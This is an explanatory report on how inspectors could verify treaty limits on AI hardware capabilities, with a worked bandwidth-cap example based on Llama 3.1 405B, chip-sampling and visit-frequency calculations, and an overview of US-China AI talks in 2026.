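# Verifying Hardware Capability Restrictions on AI Systems Through Inspection

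## What a ban on hardware capabilities restricts and what inspectors must establish

Governments can agree to limit what people do with a technology or what the equipment is able to do. In artificial intelligence (AI), the equipment is mostly the specialised computers that train and run AI models. A limit on it might cap how fast groups of those computers can exchange data, or keep radios out of a data centre. Each party would want to check that the others were complying, traditionally through inspection, in which people from another country or an international body visit the equipment and examine it. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the capabilities of AI hardware, so the evidence on whether inspection could work comes from engineering calculations, the record of weapons treaties, and laboratory tests of things like seals.

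A *capability restriction* limits what hardware can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. For example, a rule might prohibit any group of AI chips from exchanging more than a fixed amount of data per second with anything outside the group. A *use restriction* limits what people may use hardware for. An example is a rule against training new models in a particular data centre.

The same building can satisfy one rule and break the other. Its compliance with the use restriction can change from one day to the next with no change to the hardware, while it can breach the capability restriction even when switched off. To check a use restriction, inspectors need to know what ran on the machines and when, which means relying on the owner's records and probably looking at work the owner considers secret. To check a capability restriction, they can, at least in principle, examine an idle machine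 without learning what it was used for.

AI chips are *dual-use items*, goods with both permitted and prohibited uses, so a ban on hardware capabilities hampers permitted work too. The limit must also match the danger the parties are worried about. If someone can do the dangerous thing with compliant hardware, the ban fails even if inspection works perfectly. The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restricts purposes instead of capabilities, and defines a chemical weapon largely by what it is intended for.

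### AI chips, pods and the links between them

An *AI chip* is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. A model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called parameters. *Training* adjusts the parameters. The chips run the model on examples, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, apply the changes, and repeat this many thousands of times. *Inference* is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

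The largest models do not fit on one chip, so companies join chips together. A *pod* is a group of AI chips joined by very fast links so that they work as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a cabinet holding 72 GPUs. Each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the cabinet, but typically only 50 to 100 over the ordinary network between cabinets. A big data centre contains many pods, and the pod is a natural unit for a rule because speed drops so sharply at its edge.

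Training and inference send very different amounts of data across a pod's edge. When several pods train one model together, they must keep their copies of the parameters in agreement, and the updates they exchange can be as large as the model itself. A pod that answers questions only receives and sends text. A *bandwidth cap* is an upper limit on the data that may pass per second between a pod and everything outside it. If the cap is set at the right level, inference can continue but joint training becomes very slow.

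Training and inference have become harder to separate, though. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by attempting tasks and learning from the results, and much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. This complicates a restriction on use, because an inspector who sees a model generating text cannot easily tell whether the text is for customers or for a training run. A restriction on hardware capabilities avoids that question, but it may limit training less than its drafters hoped if more of training comes to resemble inference.

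### What a ban could cover

The most obvious capability to restrict is performance. A ban could set a numerical limit on speed (arithmetic operations per second), memory (how much data the chip can hold and how quickly it can read that data), or numerical precision (how many binary digits the chip uses for each number). Inference generally tolerates lower precision than training does, so a precision limit might restrict training more than inference, but this gap has narrowed as developers have learned to train at lower precision.

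The next group of rules restricts connections. It includes the bandwidth cap, a maximum pod size, and, at the strict end, a ban on any outside link. A bandwidth cap counts only the traffic that crosses the edge of a pod, so it restricts little unless the rule also limits pod size. Connections are partly visible, so an inspector can count ports and follow cables, at least where the links run between cabinets.

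The remaining group is physical parts: radios, sensors such as cameras and microphones, and actuators (parts that move something, such as motors and valves). A ban on outside links almost automatically rules out radios, because a pod without cables can still connect by radio. Sensors and actuators matter when the concern is what an AI system could observe or do in the physical world. The limit for these parts is usually zero, so there is no threshold to dispute, but the parts can be very small and a single one is enough to break the rule.

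To verify any of these restrictions, an inspector must establish that the hardware cannot do something. Timing a chip on a known calculation can show that it exceeds a speed limit, but a result under the limit gives only a lower bound on how fast the chip can run. Similarly, finding a radio proves that the hardware has one, while failing to find one is weaker evidence that it has none. Much of the inspector's confidence therefore has to come from understanding why the hardware cannot do the banned thing.

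### Absent, disabled or blocked

There are three possible reasons, and the inspector's job depends on which one applies.

The capability may be absent by design, for example because the chip has too little memory or the circuit board has no radio. The inspector then has to establish that the object matches a design the parties have agreed on and that nobody has added anything. This may require taking a few items apart and comparing them with a reference copy, a slow process that chip makers will dislike. The advantage is that anyone who later wants to restore the capability has to alter or replace the hardware. Absence by design is mainly an option for future hardware, because it does nothing about chips that companies have already made and sold.

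The capability may be present but disabled. Chip makers routinely disable parts of their chips for commercial reasons. The silicon of Nvidia's H100, for example, contains 144 processing blocks, of which the product uses 132. Besides taking a reading, the inspector therefore has to establish how the capability was disabled and whether anyone can restore it. A permanent change in the silicon and a software setting produce the same reading on the day of the visit, but the permanent change deserves much more trust afterwards.

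Equipment outside the chips may also block the capability. For instance, all of a pod's traffic may have to pass through a device that limits how much gets through. This is the least intrusive arrangement. The inspectors can supply the device or build it jointly with the inspected party, and there are far fewer such devices than chips. Inspectors need to confirm that the device works and that no other path leads out of the pod. But the chips remain just as capable, so the restriction lasts only as long as the device stays in place and works.

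It is not obvious which of these a treaty should prefer. Roughly, absence by design requires the most effort on the first visit and the least afterwards, while outside equipment requires the least at first and the most later.

### The three questions

The inspector's task can be put a little more formally. Let $c(h,t)$ be the capability of a piece of hardware $h$ at time $t$, and let $L$ be the limit. The party has promised that $c(h,t) \le L$ for every $h$ that it holds, at every $t$. The inspector sees much less than that. The party makes a *declaration*, a formal statement of the items, sites and activities that the rule covers, and the inspector sees some or all of the declared items on the days of the visits. That leaves three things to establish:

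1. Is the declared hardware within the limit?
2. Has it stayed within the limit since the last visit?
3. Is there other hardware?

These cover every violation, since the hardware is either undeclared or declared, and a violation involving declared hardware either exists on the day of a visit or happened between visits.

Inspectors determine whether declared hardware is within the limit mainly by measuring it during a *routine inspection*, a scheduled or randomly selected visit that checks a declaration. At a site with thousands of chips, they will test a sample. The inspection plan can then be judged by its *detection probability*, the chance that it finds a given violation. This probability has to be stated for a specific violation, because a plan that would almost certainly detect a thousand altered chips may easily miss a single one.

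To learn what happened between visits, an inspector needs something that preserved a trace of it. Hardware or packaging is *tamper-evident* if interference leaves a mark that an inspector can find later. It is *tamper-responsive* if interference makes the device erase its keys (the secret numbers it needs to operate) or disable itself. Without either property, an inspection in March provides very little evidence about the hardware's condition in February. More frequent visits shorten the periods between inspections but don't eliminate them.

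Inspectors cannot find out whether a party has other hardware by measuring the declared items, however carefully they do it. A party could follow the rules at every declared pod and also run an *undeclared facility*, a site that holds covered items but appears in no declaration. Treaties deal with this partly through the *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, made because another party suspects a violation. That suspicion has to come from information outside the inspection system. The amount of hidden hardware that would matter depends on the ban. A handful of undeclared chips, for example, would be of little use for training a large model.

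Inspections take place on someone else's property, where the chip designs and model parameters may be worth billions. *Managed access* means agreed limits on what inspectors see, intended to protect secrets while still letting inspectors answer their question. A capability restriction should be less intrusive to verify than a use restriction, at least when inspectors only need to examine the cabling. Verification is more intrusive when they need to examine the inside of the chip.

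### Where things stood in December 2026

The closest thing to a hardware capability rule now in force is US export control, under which the US government decides which chips companies may sell abroad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a US rule about sales, and China has not agreed to it as a limit on the capabilities of its own hardware.

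The United States and China have begun talking about AI safety again. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, since the generalist diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models.

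The new U.S.-China dialogue on AI came out of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Its first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month the two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

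Hardware has been largely absent from the agenda of the US-China talks on AI, and none of the topics proposed or expected would require chip inspections. When Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials, the talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*) expected the November round to cover the classification of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and the place of AI in wider international exchanges.

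Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is a restriction on use, and it is hard to see how an inspector in a data centre could check it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities can rent in overseas data centres.

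It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described it as scheduled. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A hardware treaty does not look close. Asia Society's analysts expect a process of at least one to two years that produces technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight and some narrow confidence-building measures, probably starting with cybersecurity and biosecurity, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Mistrust is only part of their reason. In both countries, the people who know how to evaluate advanced models are not the people with authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which they describe as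 the US government's largest reservoir of this expertise, tests models, and inspecting pods would require rather different skills.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by twelve authors, including Chinese and Western specialists. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete claims that someone could check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing, along with work with public authorities and industry.

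## A worked example of a cap on bandwidth between pods

Researchers have worked out a cap on bandwidth between pods in more detail than any other rule on connections, including a specific number. The cap relies on the difference in size between the updates that pods exchange in joint training and the text that passes in and out during inference. The pods must combine their updates before any of them can take the next training step. An update has one entry per parameter, so for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, every pod sends and receives hundreds of gigabytes at each step, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes.

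In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worked out where a cap might fall between those two quantities. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. They had in mind an agreement that the United States and China would each want to check, and they aimed for a cap that would make a large training run take about 100 times as long. They call the result an illustration, since setting a real limit would require help from AI developers who know their own systems.

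### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

The example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024 with an unusually detailed account of its training. For most of the training, each copy of the model ran on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, so Scher and Thiergart use 128 chips as the pod size. They also expect inference to be efficient at about that size.

The update for each parameter takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, and a full training step lasted about 6.2 seconds. In that time each pod had to send out a complete set of updates and take in the combined set. The traffic in each direction was therefore

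$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9}\ \text{parameters} \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{seconds}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}.$$

For inference, the unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to say which one is meant. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. A pod has eight times as many chips, so Scher and Thiergart assume 40,000 tokens per second, which gives

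$$\frac{40{,}000\ \text{tokens/s} \times 17\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}} = 85\ \text{KB/s}.$$

Writing answers is slower than reading prompts, and comes to about 17 KB/s on the same assumptions. As a cross-check, the paper also calculates the rate at which each pod took in text during Llama's training, which was 45 KB/s. It uses the highest figure, 85 KB/s, so that the cap leaves enough bandwidth for inference. On that figure, training uses about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

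However, nobody training under a cap would exchange full updates every six seconds. Researchers have found that training needs much less communication if each pod takes many steps alone between exchanges and compresses what it shares. Based on the literature at the time, Scher and Thiergart assumed that each exchange could be 100 times smaller and happen 100 times less often. This cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 10,000, to about 8 GB every ten minutes, or 13.1 MB/s, which is roughly the speed of a good home internet connection.

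| Traffic across the edge of a 128-chip pod | Rate in the busier direction |
|---|---|
| Training, full updates at every step | 131 GB/s |
| Training, updates 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed cap | 125 KB/s |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Inference, writing answers | 17 KB/s |

The proposed cap of 125 KB/s, or one megabit per second, gives inference about 50% more bandwidth than it needs. It is also about 100 times too low for the low-communication version of training. An exchange meant to happen every ten minutes would take 18 hours, and a three-month training run would take about 26 years.

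A pod has to load the model before it can answer questions, and under the same cap of 125 KB/s, Llama's roughly 800 gigabytes would take about 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart therefore add a switch that lets the pod use a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre, the model loads in 16 seconds.

They leave the details of these exceptions to future work, but one full model load every 48 hours averages 4.7 MB/s, nearly 40 times the cap and more than a third of what low-communication training needs. So an agreement would also have to limit how much data may pass under the exceptions, and in which direction. A pod that needs to load a finished model has no obvious need to send out that much data.

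### Whether the gap has lasted

The calculation assumes a 2024 model, 2024 chips and text data. Much has changed since then, and the changes do not all shift the result in the same direction.

Larger models widen the gap, at least where pods exchange full updates, because the updates grow with the number of parameters while a token still needs only about 17 bits. Larger models would also still fit in a pod, since 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes of fast memory, enough for a model with about 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Scher and Thiergart's figure for tokens is generous, because text compresses well and they think less than one bit per token is likely.

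Their margin is thinner if developers split the model itself between pods, so that each pod holds some of its layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. For each token, Llama would then pass on 16,384 numbers instead of one 17-bit label. Scher and Thiergart put the gap between this traffic and inference at 1,000 or more, far below 1.5 million. The cap still holds in their worked case, where a very large model would process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, while Llama's actual training processed 2.6 million. But the intermediate results grow more slowly than the model does, so with this method the margin gradually shrinks as models get larger.

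Faster chips leave the ratio roughly unchanged, since they speed up training and inference alike, but they make the cap itself outdated. A newer pod that read ten times as many tokens per second would need 850 KB/s, so a cap of 125 KB/s would restrict the inference it was meant to permit. If the parties raised the cap for all pods, the older ones would have ten times the bandwidth they need. The sensible rule is probably a separate cap for each type of pod, with a schedule for revising it. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is already uncertain because they scaled up from 16 chips to 128, although larger groups usually get more out of each chip. They call this a major source of error.

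Faster chips also make it easier to train a model within a single pod, which no cap on bandwidth between pods can prevent. MIRI researchers calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the level at which their draft treaty, described below, would ban training. A pod of 128 would need three months. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 40 times as many operations, so one such pod would have needed about a decade, but a pod of much faster chips could do it in a fraction of that time. A limit on pod size therefore has to restrict total computing power as well as the number of chips.

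The gap does not hold for images and video. A one-megabyte picture takes eight seconds to leave the pod at the proposed rate, and 128 chips can generate pictures much faster than that. A single high-definition video stream needs about five times the entire cap. Scher and Thiergart say they are unsure how to deal with this. They suggest keeping most pods to text and placing the rest under closer supervision, or letting models take in images but produce only text. This would rule out part of the business for a company whose customers upload video and expect pictures back, though the restriction may have seemed modest in 2024.

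A cap would also hamper some inference on text. Operators often use one set of machines to read prompts and another to write answers, and the data passed between them is far bulkier than the text. Under a cap, both jobs would have to happen inside the same pod. Supercomputers that run climate models and other simulations also move large amounts of data between machines. Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found no quantitative analysis of which threshold would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate work of this kind.

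Reinforcement learning may be the most serious change, because the cap does not slow the inference that produces the model's attempts. Suppose the cap makes the exchange of updates 100 times slower, and steps that require this exchange take up a tenth of the run. The run then takes about 11 times as long. If those steps take up only a hundredth of the run, it takes about twice as long. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a version of this, in which most of the computing goes into generating synthetic data for other models to learn from, and they accept that interconnect limits might then slow training very little. The cap would still cause some delay, because the pods that generate the attempts need fresh copies of the parameters from time to time and would have to wait for the next exception to get them. How much that would slow a developer down is an open question.

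### What inspectors would check

Inspectors could do most of their work at the edge of the pod, without seeing any code, data or parameters. They would first have to trace every link that leaves a pod, to confirm that the pod's fast links all stay inside it. The type of cable is weak evidence that a link meets the cap, because even ordinary Ethernet usually carries at least a gigabit per second, 1,000 times the cap. Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties use approved slow cables and monitor their supply so that nobody substitutes faster ones.

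A throttling device at the pod's edge limits the bandwidth. In Scher and Thiergart's design, this is a physical switch with one slow and one fast setting, built so that an inspector or a camera can see which is in use. Inspectors would also need to check that the slow setting is slow by sending data through the device and timing it, and they would probably want to take a few devices apart. A data centre with 100,000 chips in pods of 128 would have about 780 of these devices if each pod has one, which is a manageable number.

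For the exceptions, inspectors need a record of when each switch moved to the fast setting, how long it stayed there and how much data went each way. A camera can record the times, but a meter in or next to the device has to measure the data, and the parties have to trust that meter as much as they trust the throttle.

Secret links are the hardest item, and they would not have to be fast. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 megabits per second, about what a 5G phone achieves, could let a pod take part in a distributed training run, and their adjusted figure of 13.1 MB/s is a fifth of that. They suggest putting each pod inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, which inspectors would also have to check. They expect these security problems can be solved, but this is a judgement, and they report no trial of such an inspection in a working data centre.

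These checks describe the pod only on the day of the visit. People can move cables in an afternoon, so the arrangement relies heavily on cameras between visits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list of in-person audits, cameras and cable inspections, and adds tamper-resistant enclosures and the chips' own logs of their communications. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

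Because the network is easy to change, a government could also drop the restriction quickly if it decided to leave the agreement. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors would see it happen, which has some value, but the chips would be ready for large-scale training almost as soon as someone reconnected them.

### A limit inside the chip

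Alternatively, the chip itself could enforce the limit. In the "fixed set" proposal, developed by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, each chip communicates at full speed only with a group of authorised chips, such as the other 127 in its pod, and more slowly with anything else. Adding a cable would not get around the limit, because the chip at the end of it would still send data slowly. The restriction would also remain if someone sold or moved the chip.

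No chips work this way yet. The H100 has fast links within a pod, and Nvidia has sold the H800, a version with slower links, to comply with export rules, but neither chip checks whether it is connected to an authorised chip. A fixed set would therefore cover only new chips, unless engineers found a secure way to retrofit the old ones. Inspectors would also have to establish that the limiting circuit inside the chip works and that no software update can switch it off. When a chip broke, someone would have to authorise its replacement to join the set.

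The wording of the limit matters as much as the mechanism. Ansari describes an idea from a US Commerce Department request for public comment, which would hold communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s. By the Llama calculation, that is 76 times more than low-communication training needs. If the limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 128 chips could exchange 128 GB/s in total, almost exactly what conventional training of Llama 3.1 required. Inspectors could fully verify compliance with a rule like this even if it restricted almost nothing.

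*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the mechanisms that could make a chip eligible for export.

Much of the apparent disagreement about how soon these limits could be ready comes from comparing two different designs. Scher and Thiergart consider limits that use networking equipment highly feasible within two years, and Ansari calls external limits on cluster size "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Scher and Thiergart give the fixed set a medium rating and three to five years, while Ansari labels chip-to-chip networking restrictions inside the chip "speculative", the lowest grade on a four-point scale, for ideas without a clear route to implementation.

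Scher and Thiergart still disagree with Ansari about the chip-level version, partly because they used different rating methods, neither of which involved building anything. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their medium rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the technical problem in a year. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their ratings. Ansari graded each mechanism on what developers have publicly documented so far, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

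*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make governance features in chips secure enough against a determined owner. Ansari, drawing on the same line of work, adds another four years for such chips to become sufficiently widespread. A fixed set agreed in 2027 might then take full effect in the early to mid-2030s. CNAS considered tamper-evident chips the promising next step and thought they could be good enough where inspectors visit occasionally.

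### Training over slow links

The main objection to any bandwidth cap is that methods for training over slow links keep improving. The published research goes back to at least 2019, but the most relevant work began in 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then exchange only the net change.

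When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the evidence came from small models. The DiLoCo team had matched ordinary training on a model with 150 million parameters while communicating 500 times less often. Another group repeated the experiment at 1.1 billion parameters and fell slightly behind ordinary training with exchanges every 125 steps, and further behind with exchanges every 500. For compression, Scher and Thiergart relied on a method that shrank updates 117-fold without loss, but its developers had shown this only for fine-tuning, the lighter training that adapts a finished model. The two factors of 100 come from these results. Multiplying them was a guess, as Scher and Thiergart say, because nobody had shown that the savings fully combine.

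Later work suggests the guess was reasonable. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 DeepMind result in which training needed about 100 times less bandwidth than before and the model performed comparably. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest example is Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the model's developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data. Because this was a full training run, it provides the evidence that the 2024 estimate most lacked.

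This result does not break the proposed cap. Using 146 instead of 100 in the Llama calculation lowers the training requirement from 13.1 to about 9 MB/s, still some 70 times the limit. Covenant-72B is also less than a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. But the cap could lose its value without failing completely. Every tenfold improvement in communication removes a tenfold slowdown, and a government that wanted a model badly enough might accept a run that took ten times as long. Nobody knows whether another factor of 70 is available, but the first factor of 10,000 or so took only a few years, so it would be unwise to rule it out.

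In modelling published in May 2026, Rahman concluded that distributed training could exceed the computing thresholds in existing laws and proposed agreements. This is more relevant to chips outside the cap than to pods under it, because Rahman assumed connections far faster than one megabit per second.

Because of this trend, Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of such limits "increasingly questionable" and would use them only alongside mechanisms that track or limit the total amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful. They thought better methods were unlikely to close the gap between updates and text, but accepted that the limit would have to change over time.

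### Revising the cap or switching the hardware off

The cap could be tightened somewhat, but not below the bandwidth that inference needs. The pod needs 85 KB/s if its text is uncompressed, but only 5 KB/s at one bit per token. Compression would therefore allow a cap of about 7 KB/s with the same headroom, which would offset a 17-fold improvement in the bandwidth efficiency of training. Changing the cap is fairly easy if networking equipment enforces it, but a limit fixed in silicon could not be changed after manufacture. Each reduction also makes it harder to handle images and long documents, and tightening stops working once training needs no more bandwidth than inference.

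A lower cap also does nothing about undeclared chips, so most of these researchers pair it with chip tracking. Most of Rahman's countermeasures involve some form of chip tracking. Rahman would also use whistleblowers and forensic accounting, and would require owners to register clusters that exceed a threshold for memory as well as one for computing speed.

The most complete attempt to write capability restrictions and their verification into law is a draft treaty from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs, which is a use restriction, and let the treaty's technical body impose capability restrictions to make the ban easier to check. Under Article VII, this body may limit the bandwidth and delay between chips, their speed, their memory bandwidth or their numerical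 precision. Owners would have to accept continuous verification on site, which may include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. The bandwidth threshold only defines which chips belong to a cluster and does not limit what they may do. It is 25,000 times higher than the proposed cap because the drafters did not want to include people with ordinary internet connections. Each party must submit a register of its clusters, including the links between the chips, and update it at least every 90 days.

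To keep up with the pace of change, the draft lets the head of the technical body alter the size of a covered cluster, or the training thresholds, immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, each have a veto. This is fast by treaty standards, but either government could block every tightening. Article VIII also addresses the main objection by restricting research into distributed training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The restriction would also be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers are thinking about, mostly through interviews and whistleblowers.

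If the technical body decides that current methods cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, the draft requires the owner to power it off, and inspectors or approved equipment must continually confirm that it stays off. This is much easier to check than a bandwidth limit. AI chips need racks, cooling and a great deal of electricity to run, so power readings or a camera may be enough. Scher and Thiergart mention the simplest proof, which is to stack the chips on a table. At 2025 prices, shutting down a pod of 128 H100s would idle about $4 million in chips alone, so the owner has a strong incentive to help inspectors find a method that works.

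## How many inspections are needed and how often

The number of items inspectors need to sample depends on how many items a violation would involve, and the number of visits they need depends on how long the violation would last. Both calculations are short, but they rely on assumptions that the inspected party may be able to make false.

### Sampling chips and pods

Suppose a site declares $N$ items, its owner has secretly altered $r$ of them, and inspectors pick $n$ at random. Each altered item escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/N$, so the chance that the inspectors miss all of them is roughly

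$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{r}.$$

If the owner of a site with 9,984 chips has altered 100 of them, scattered at random, inspectors need to check about 295 chips, or 3% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The number of checks needed is roughly $3N/r$, where $N$ is the number of chips at the site and $r$ is the number altered. If the owner must alter 1% of the chips to gain anything, about 300 checks are enough at any large site. If altering 100 chips is enough to gain something at a site of any size, a site with a million chips needs about 29,500 checks.

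Checks are rarely perfect. If a check detects an altered chip only half the time, inspectors need to examine about 590 chips. This assumes that missing one altered chip doesn't make missing another more likely. If the test cannot detect a particular kind of alteration, a larger sample won't help, even if it includes all 9,984 chips.

Sampling also works poorly when the violation is concentrated. If the owner has altered one whole pod and the inspectors sample pods, they must check 75 of the 78 for a 95% chance of finding it. With two altered pods the number falls to 61, and with five to about 35. The bandwidth cap has this problem because it relies on one throttling device per pod, and a single bad device breaks the rule. At a site this size, the inspectors may as well check all 78 devices.

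Inspectors need far fewer checks if they know what the violation would look like. If it shows on every chip in an altered pod, they can find it with 78 checks by inspecting one chip per pod.

### How much hardware matters

To choose a value for $r$ in the formula, someone has to decide how large a violation is worth finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons, uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists this as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of either material,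 but 50% for material that would first need further enrichment or time in a reactor.

Geist considers a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium the significant quantity is 75 kg, so a state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to divert that much. To have a 50% chance of catching a dummy, inspectors count all 100 assemblies and measure five. By the same formula, a 90% chance would take 15 measurements.

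There is no agreed significant quantity for AI chips. One possible figure is 16, because MIRI's draft treaty would cover clusters larger than 16 H100s. If 16 of 9,984 chips were altered, inspectors would need to check about 1,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the figure were instead 128, a full pod, they would need to check about 230. The choice between the two depends on a judgement about what 16 chips can do, which will change as chips improve.

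Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this kind of sampling to AI early on. The scheme verifies a use restriction, namely a rule on large training runs. Each chip saves a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and inspectors later read the records on a sample of chips. One chip that took part in a forbidden run is enough to expose it. In each monitoring period of $T_m$ days, the number of chips to inspect is

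$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-uv)}, \qquad u = \frac{H}{aTC}, \qquad v = 1-e^{-fT_m}.$$

Here $p$ is the detection probability, $C$ is the number of chips the party owns, $a$ is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, and $f$ is the number of snapshots per day. The forbidden run has size $H$ and length $T$. The share of the chips that the run would need is $u$, which takes the place of $r/N$, and $v$ is the chance that a given chip has saved at least one snapshot during the period.

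With Shavit's figures, inspectors need about 2.4 checks a year for every run of the forbidden size that the owner's whole stock of chips could complete in a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes 24,300 checks a year. Catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations takes 771, and catching one of about $10^{26}$ takes 60.

Shavit also estimated that catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 checks a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, this would occupy 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. On the same assumptions, lowering the threshold to $10^{24}$ operations, where MIRI's draft would ban training, would raise the number of inspectors to about 2,300. The assumed rate of 1,000 chips a year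 covers reading a serial number and a log and looking for signs of tampering. Checks would take longer if verifying a capability restriction required measuring or opening each chip.

### How often to visit

If visits come at random moments, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, a violation lasting $T$ years escapes all of them with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. Inspectors therefore catch it with probability

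$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

For a violation that lasts three months, $T$ is 0.25, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about twelve visits a year. A one-month violation takes 36 visits a year, and a one-week violation about 156. If each visit has only a 50% chance of detecting the violation, these numbers double. Twelve visits with 295 checks each come to about 3,500 checks a year, which at Shavit's rate would take three or four inspectors for a single site. Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are much less frequent than twelve a year.

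Monthly visits on a fixed schedule are certain to overlap with any violation that lasts longer than a month, whereas random visits can leave long gaps by chance. But an owner who knows the schedule can fit a shorter violation between two visits without risking detection. Inspectors can combine the two methods by guaranteeing a minimum number of visits and adding some at random.

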